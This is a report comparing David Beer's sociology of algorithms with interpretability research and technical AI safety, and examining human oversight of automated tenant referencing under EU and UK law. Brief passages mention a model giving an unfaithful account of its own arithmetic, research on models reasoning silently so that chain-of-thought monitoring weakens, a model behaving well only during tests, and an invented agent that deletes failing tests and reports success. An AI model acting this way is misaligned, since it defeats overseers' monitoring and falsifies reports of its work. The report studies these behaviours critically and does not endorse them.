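In 2023 Beer predicted that explainable AI would get "further away". The main evidence against him is from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models reached particular answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internal features representing Texas led it to answer Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that they had found part of the mechanism, because changing it changed the answer as they expected.

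They also compared the model's workings with its own explanation. When they asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. In fact, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. An official who asked a model for its reasons could therefore get a fluent but wrong answer.

The Dallas experiment poses a problem for a strong version of Fazi's argument, since a person could name the concept, find it and swap it. But the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Other researchers are trying different approaches. According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Interpretability*, Naomi Saphra thinks the field pays too much attention to finished models, and she studies how models change during training. According to *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*,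 from a newsletter of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, Bryon Aragam says that even the biggest networks can have interpretability built in from the start.

Some evidence also supports Beer. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. As this ability grows, monitoring that relies on written reasoning becomes less effective.

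Whether Beer was right therefore depends on what "further away" means. Researchers can explain much more about how language models work internally than they could in 2023, so in absolute terms he was wrong. But the models can also do much more, and the share of their behaviour that anyone can explain may well have shrunk. Beer doesn't distinguish between these two senses. Others can also reach a forecast like his without his historical argument. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar argues that explanation may never catch up, simply because models keep growing, but he thinks this is less of a problem than it seems.

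Developers' own remarks support the "will to automate" more than the pursuit of opacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that people were right to be concerned. He was calling for more understanding, while his company continued to sell the models. Beer could find some support for the glamour of mystery in journalism, such as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which described "superhuman intelligence models" as a black box even to their creators. But that glamour is in the coverage and doesn't explain why engineers build models as they do.

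### What European law requires

Beer wrote while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and he described it as resting on a need for explainability. The final law requires less than his description suggests. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions and technical documentation, and the systems must keep logs. These duties don't require anyone to trace an answer through the layers of a neural network.

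The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, where an organisation relied on a high-risk system. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Much of this information is about the institution, and Beer's approach is well suited to finding it. A bank could provide that information without solving interpretability, but it would have trouble explaining the main elements of a decision if it couldn't tell what drove the system's score.

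The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other transparency duties already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training content. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system.

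Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* discusses a blunter approach from some US senators, who suggested in a roadmap for AI policy that opaque systems may be unacceptable wherever the law requires a clear understanding of how a system operates. This would put the burden on whoever wants to automate. It is probably the policy proposal closest to Beer's worry about automating first and understanding later, though it doesn't draw on his work.

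### Beer and technical AI safety

Technical AI safety is research that tries to make AI models behave as intended and to detect when they don't, through training, testing, monitoring and study of their internals. The comparison with Beer's work is this report's own. His 2023 article mentions calls for a six-month pause in AI development in one sentence and goes no further into the risks that prompted them. His Fragment post on the will to know doesn't discuss catastrophic risk or alignment, which is the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.

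| | Beer | Technical AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Algorithms together with the organisations that use them and the ideas that promote them | Models, including their training, behaviour and internals |
| What counts as failure | A system narrows people's chances or puts a decision beyond question, even if it works as designed | A model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend |
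| What counts as evidence | Histories, interviews, marketing material and social theory | Experiments, tests and measurements of a model's internals |
| Remedy | Seldom stated; his argument points towards asking why an organisation should automate at all | Change the training, monitor the model, restrict its use or withhold it |

Two invented cases show how much Beer's concerns can differ from those of technical AI safety. In the first, a landlord buys tenant-scoring software that reliably rejects people with irregular earnings, as the landlord intended. A technical safety researcher may find nothing wrong with the model, while Beer would find a great deal to study. In the second, a company asks an AI agent to fix a program, and the agent deletes the tests the program was failing and reports success. Beer could explain why the company was so ready to hand over the work, but he couldn't predict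 whether the agent would do the same thing again.

Some critics go further and treat AI safety as a distraction. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 has complained that coverage of extinction risk pulls attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Beer doesn't make this complaint in the 2023 article, and a sociological approach doesn't have to lead to it. *A sociology without humans* (2026) discusses AI as a threat to humanity and asks how sociologists should respond.

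A technical safety researcher's best reply to Beer is that some dangers can only be found by examining the model. If a model behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, neither interviews with its buyers nor a history of the field will reveal this. Researchers can also learn from experiments that they are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues would have had to give up their account of the Dallas answer if swapping Texas for California had made no difference. Beer never puts his claim that the field pursued the unknowable to a comparable test, and his method doesn't require him to revise it when his own quotations count against it.

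Beer's side can answer that somebody has to decide what "intended" means. His forthcoming article *What ought AI do?* (2026) takes up this question, using Simmel's idea that an "ought" depends on relationships and circumstances to examine who prescribes the behaviour of AI models, and on what authority. It seems to be the closest he has come to addressing alignment. A perfectly aligned tenant-scoring model would carry out the landlord's wishes more effectively, but that wouldn't help the tenant. Tests of a model alone can't show how algorithms redistribute opportunity and risk, which the social scientist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, identifies as a central subject for social research.

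The data scientist Ben Green makes a similar reply about evidence. Hendrix (2026) reports in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* that Green argues that what a system does in use matters more than its accuracy or fairness scores. The same applies to explanations. Other researchers can judge whether Lindsey and colleagues correctly traced the route from Dallas to Austin, but a map of the model's features doesn't give a tenant rejected by a landlord's software what they need, which is someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

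## Human oversight of automated decisions

Many organisations promise that someone has the authority to reverse an automated decision. They usually do this by keeping a human in the loop, a person who reviews, approves or can overturn the software's output. Beer has studied why organisations want such a person, first by examining an advertisement and then by interviewing people who help decide who gets a home.

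David Beer's chapter "Overstepping and the Navigation of the Perceived Limits of Algorithmic Thinking", in his 2023 book, opens with a full-page advertisement that the private bank Investec ran in the Financial Times on 7 March 2020. Investec asked readers whether an algorithm or a human being would be more likely to grant them a mortgage, with the question printed over a black-and-white photograph of somebody sitting comfortably. Beer uses "overstepping" to mean crossing a limit that people sense automation shouldn't cross. In his reading, Investec was trying to stay within that limit by using automation without appearing too automated.

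Beer thinks Investec was offering a different version of algorithmic decision-making, with a human visibly put back in, rather than a way to do without algorithms. In his 2017 paper, the word "algorithm" helped to sell a system. By 2020, a bank could also sell itself by hinting at the word's bad reputation. But Investec's advert doesn't show how the bank decides on mortgages, or whether the human it features could overrule a decision.

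### The Code Encounters project

Beer's later research with Alison Wallace, Roger Burrows, Alexandra Ciocănel and James Cussens deals much more directly with real decisions. The Nuffield Foundation funded their project, which ran from January 2022 to December 2023, and the University of York's *Code encounters* describes it as the first UK examination of risk-profiling technologies in housing. The team carried out just over 120 in-depth interviews with tenants, landlords, letting agents, mortgage brokers, lenders, insurers, trade bodies, and the firms that build and run the tools.

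The tools differ by type of housing. In private renting, the team studied referencing services such as HomeLet and LettingsHub, which check an applicant's identity, credit history, income and past rent payments for a landlord. In social housing they studied checks on whether an applicant can afford the rent, and in mortgage lending they studied credit-risk decisions. Open Banking, which is spreading across all three, lets an applicant give a company access to their current account transactions. These reveal far more than a record of missed payments.

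The team found that adoption was uneven and hesitant and that human input was highly valued, but also that there was a tendency to imitate others by automating more and collecting more data. They published a policy briefing for each type of housing. The project's summary recommends greater awareness of how important it has become for people to manage their digital profiles. This is sensible advice for someone applying for a flat, but on its own it leaves the work to the applicant and places no obligation on the firm doing the profiling.

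### Automation hesitancy

In *Automation hesitancy*, Beer, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 50 of the interviews, all about private renting. They chose the sector because they expected automation to be well advanced there, but they found people "stepping quite gingerly towards automation". They divide this hesitancy into three parts.

Confidence deficits arise when people don't trust an automated process enough to rely on its result. One referencing firm automated a step only once it was very confident in it, and the firm was also insured against its own human and technical errors. A manager at a property platform worried about fraud, ransomware and letting agencies losing control of their books. A mortgage broker from the wider project worried about having to justify decisions under heavy regulation.

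**Established limits** are the points at which firms keep a person involved. The insured firm had someone read every report in full, even for an obviously strong applicant, which took "a minute or two". At another firm, most applicants passed automatically, some failed at once, and staff quickly reviewed the borderline cases. An employee there estimated that the technology handled 95% or more of the process.

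**Notional horizons** are the futures people expect, which affect what they do now. One worker in tenant referencing thought complete automation would never come but wanted to move closer to it responsibly. Another participant blamed "landlord inertia" for slow adoption and expected younger landlords to embrace the tools. The limits on automation are therefore provisional, and a firm that insists on human review today may drop it when it trusts the software more.

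This is a useful correction to the idea that organisations automate whatever they can, including the stronger versions of Beer's own "will to automate". But the concept covers both firms where a person reads everything and firms where people see only a small share of cases, and these protect applicants very differently. Many of the interviewees also had reasons to defend human judgement, since exercising it is their job. Beer and colleagues report that interviewees were sincerely confident that a person notices what software misses, but they didn't measure how often either one is wrong.

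A service's appearance is also a poor guide to how automated it is. One participant described a referencing service that tenants would take for fully automated, although 50 people sat in a room doing the references. A regulator who inspected only the website would have made the same mistake.

### What people mean by "manual"

For *Valuing the manual* (2024), the same team searched the wider set of interviews for every use of the word "manual". Staff used it to mark off the human part of a process at three stages. It meant filling in or updating a form at the input stage, checking (for example, by phoning an employer) at the processing stage, and approving or refusing the application at the output stage.

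People often attached value to the word "manual". One insurer would never switch off manual intervention, because it would lose customers whose circumstances didn't fit the standard terms. Some referencing services sold a basic automated report and a more expensive one in which a person checked the documents. But "manual" could also mean slow, monotonous and prone to misfiling.

The word "manual" is a problem for oversight because it covers both typing in an address and deciding whether someone gets a home. A company that truthfully calls its process manual may mean only that people do the typing. One worker described a rival's process as automated and then immediately as "effectively" manual.

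The article is strongest on manual approval, where it gives good evidence that some people can overrule the system. A participant explained that applicants may fail referencing because they can't prove one part of their income, even when the part they have proved is more than enough. The letting agent then phones the referencing company and asks for a manual approval, which bypasses the algorithm. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on having an agent who makes that call.

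One social landlord described software that returned "accept", "refuse" or "defer" based partly on whether an applicant would have a set amount of disposable income left. Staff had repeatedly lowered that amount during the cost-of-living crisis because more applicants were failing, and it was £5 at the time of the interview. Lowering it helped every later applicant near the threshold, whereas overriding the result for one applicant would have left the rule unchanged for everyone else.

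These two articles shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because they draw on overlapping interviews and repeat some quotations. Much of the second article's evidence on checking also comes from a single referencing worker.

### The ordinal tenant

In *Algorithmic tenancies and the ordinal tenant*, Wallace, Beer and colleagues (2025) combined the 50 private-rental interviews with a survey of landlords. They argue that digital profiling has produced an "ordinal tenant", someone whose access to housing depends on their position in a ranking. The term adapts the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy's idea of an ordinal society, in which organisations use data to score and order people. The ordinal tenant is a concrete case of metric power, because measurements based on someone's bank account are passed to a landlord and affect where that person can live. They also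 raise concerns about privacy, discrimination and the exclusion of marginalised groups.

Ranking applicants limits what a reviewer can put right. Correcting a mistake may settle whether an applicant can afford the rent, but if several people want the flat, the applicant can still come second after the correction. According to *Living by the Score in Social Housing*, automated assessments that add up income and debts and generate risk scores are increasingly replacing conversations with housing officers in social housing too.

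### One application, step by step

*Finding a Place to Live in an Ordinal Society* includes a short story about Jordan, who has an offer of a better-paid job in London and applies for a flat. The Open Banking check marks a recent rise in medical spending as "irregular". Jordan's employer confirms that the salary is sufficient, but the rating stays at "amber". The landlord asks for six months' rent in advance, which Jordan can't pay, so Jordan loses the flat.

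The account below fills in Jordan's story with procedures from the interviews. These procedures come from different organisations, so no single firm necessarily works this way. The rent, salary and reviewer's reasoning are invented.

Suppose Jordan applies for a tenancy at £1,200 a month, and the referencing firm requires an annual income of 30 times the monthly rent, or £36,000. Jordan will earn £40,000 and passes that test, but the software also examines spending. No human reviewer has seen the application yet. Someone at the firm could change the income rule or the definition of irregular spending, but the landlord probably couldn't, since Beer and colleagues note that the proprietary software isn't customisable. Jordan consented to the bank check but doesn't know how the software treats a payment to a clinic. One social landlord in the interviews let applicants send two months of bank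 statements instead, an option Jordan may not have.

The software now sorts Jordan's application into pass, fail or review. Jordan is lucky to be borderline, because that makes human review more likely. At the firm with the quick reviews, staff said that some applicants failed instantly and that people reviewed the cases in between. An applicant whom the software wrongly places well below the line would most need a reviewer, but might never get one.

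In the manual review, a referencer opens the report and sees the income, the transactions and the word "irregular". They can phone the employer, as staff in the interviews often did. They can't tell from a bank statement whether the medical costs will continue, and to find out they would have to ask about Jordan's health. If the review lasts a minute or two, there is little time for this. The interviews show that some firms can approve an applicant manually, so this reviewer might have been able to change amber to green. In the story nobody did, and Jordan has no way to find out whether the reviewer lacked the power or chose not to use it.

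The landlord may see the colour and a brief explanation without seeing the transactions behind them. One participant stressed that the result is only a recommendation and that the agent and landlord make the decision, but a busy landlord can simply choose someone with a green rating. Since May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act has stopped landlords in England from demanding more than a month's rent in advance. A landlord could no longer demand six months' rent from Jordan, but could still refuse the application or ask for a guarantor.

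To challenge the result, Jordan can ask the firm for a copy of the personal data it holds. The firm normally has a month to reply, and by then somebody else is living in the flat. If Jordan complains, the firm can say it only made a recommendation, and the landlord can say they relied on the firm. Although a human took part at two stages, nobody is both required to explain the result and able to reverse it in time.

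### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use, and it sets out what those overseers must be able to do. Beer's team doesn't make the comparison, but their interviews give some idea of how well an ordinary referencing process would meet these requirements.

| What Article 14 wants an overseer to be able to do | Evidence from the housing interviews |
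|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Staff trust themselves to spot what looks wrong, but a landlords' representative didn't fully understand some automated reports |
| Stay aware of the temptation to rely too much on the output | Nobody measured this, and some reviews are very short |
| Interpret the output correctly | Referencers read documents and phone employers to make sense of a case |
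| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Some companies approve applicants manually after a phone call |
| Interrupt the system safely | The articles give no example |

A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them training, authority and support. These duties are demanding on paper, but they won't apply to uses such as credit scoring until December 2027. The Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its preamble cites access to housing as one reason. A tenant score based on credit and income would probably qualify, but a simple set of hand-written rules might not count as AI at all. The Act also generally doesn't cover a British firm scoring a tenant for a British landlord.

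UK law instead starts from whether a human took part in the decision. The older rule largely barred organisations from making significant decisions solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most of these decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health information, which could matter to Jordan if the software used payments to a clinic.

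A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". If the referencer's minute or two counts as meaningful, Jordan loses the specific rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, because the law treats the decision as already made by a human. Jordan keeps general data protection rights, but they are slower and less direct. Firms therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer, since doing so can reduce their obligations. Whether it does depends largely on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

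In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a scoring company to argue that it only advises. British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

### Can reviewers do what the law asks?

Ben Green thinks that people often can't oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that research suggests people do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that these policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a poor system by pointing to the person supervising it, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame rather than whoever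 chose the system.

Later experiments mostly support the first objection. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These findings are worrying for tenant referencing, which is similar to lending.

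Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Referencing could be one of these cases, because a reviewer who can phone an employer has information that the software lacks, but nobody has tested this.

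The housing research also supports Green's second objection. Beer and colleagues cite an experiment by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, who found that people see algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human is in the loop. Beer's team treats this as matching their own finding that human involvement reassures people. Green would see the same result as a warning, because the reassurance doesn't depend on whether the human catches any errors. I think Green is right about that, because participants' confidence in human review explains why firms keep it but gives regulators almost no evidence about whether it works.

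Human judgement can also introduce errors. Letting agents in the interviews valued meeting applicants in person, and a feel for a "good tenant" can easily include prejudice about accent, race or receiving benefits. A reviewer with complete freedom to overrule the software could act on that prejudice.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would then be able to review the case. A version for referencing firms would be fairly cheap. A firm could plant known mistakes in a sample of reports, count how many its reviewers caught, and publish that figure along with how often reviewers overruled the software. Code Encounters has no such figures, and its interviews couldn't have supplied them.

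### A bigger loop

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork among developers of music recommendation systems, argues in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018) that if no human is visible in the loop, "you just need to look for a bigger loop". People write the rules, choose the data, adjust the thresholds and repair what breaks, so an apparently automatic decision depends on many human decisions.

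The housing interviews fit Seaver's description better than the phrase "human in the loop", although Beer's team uses that phrase. In Jordan's case, somebody decided that a rise in medical spending was suspicious, and somebody else decided how far a flag should lower a rating, both before the referencer was involved. A rule that covers only the referencer leaves out the people whose choices affected thousands of applicants.

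Seaver's point is limited as a guide to regulation because people are present throughout almost any system, including a terrible one. Their presence therefore can't be the test of good oversight. Setting a threshold for everyone is a different job from stopping one wrongful refusal, and an applicant needs people to do both properly.

It is also uncertain how far the housing evidence applies elsewhere, because it comes from one sector in one country. Most of the systems there produce a report and do nothing further until someone reads it. None of the research tested autonomous AI agents, which can carry out a long series of actions without approval. A referencer who doubts a report can phone the employer before the landlord decides, but that check would come too late if an agent had already rejected the applicant and offered the flat to someone else.
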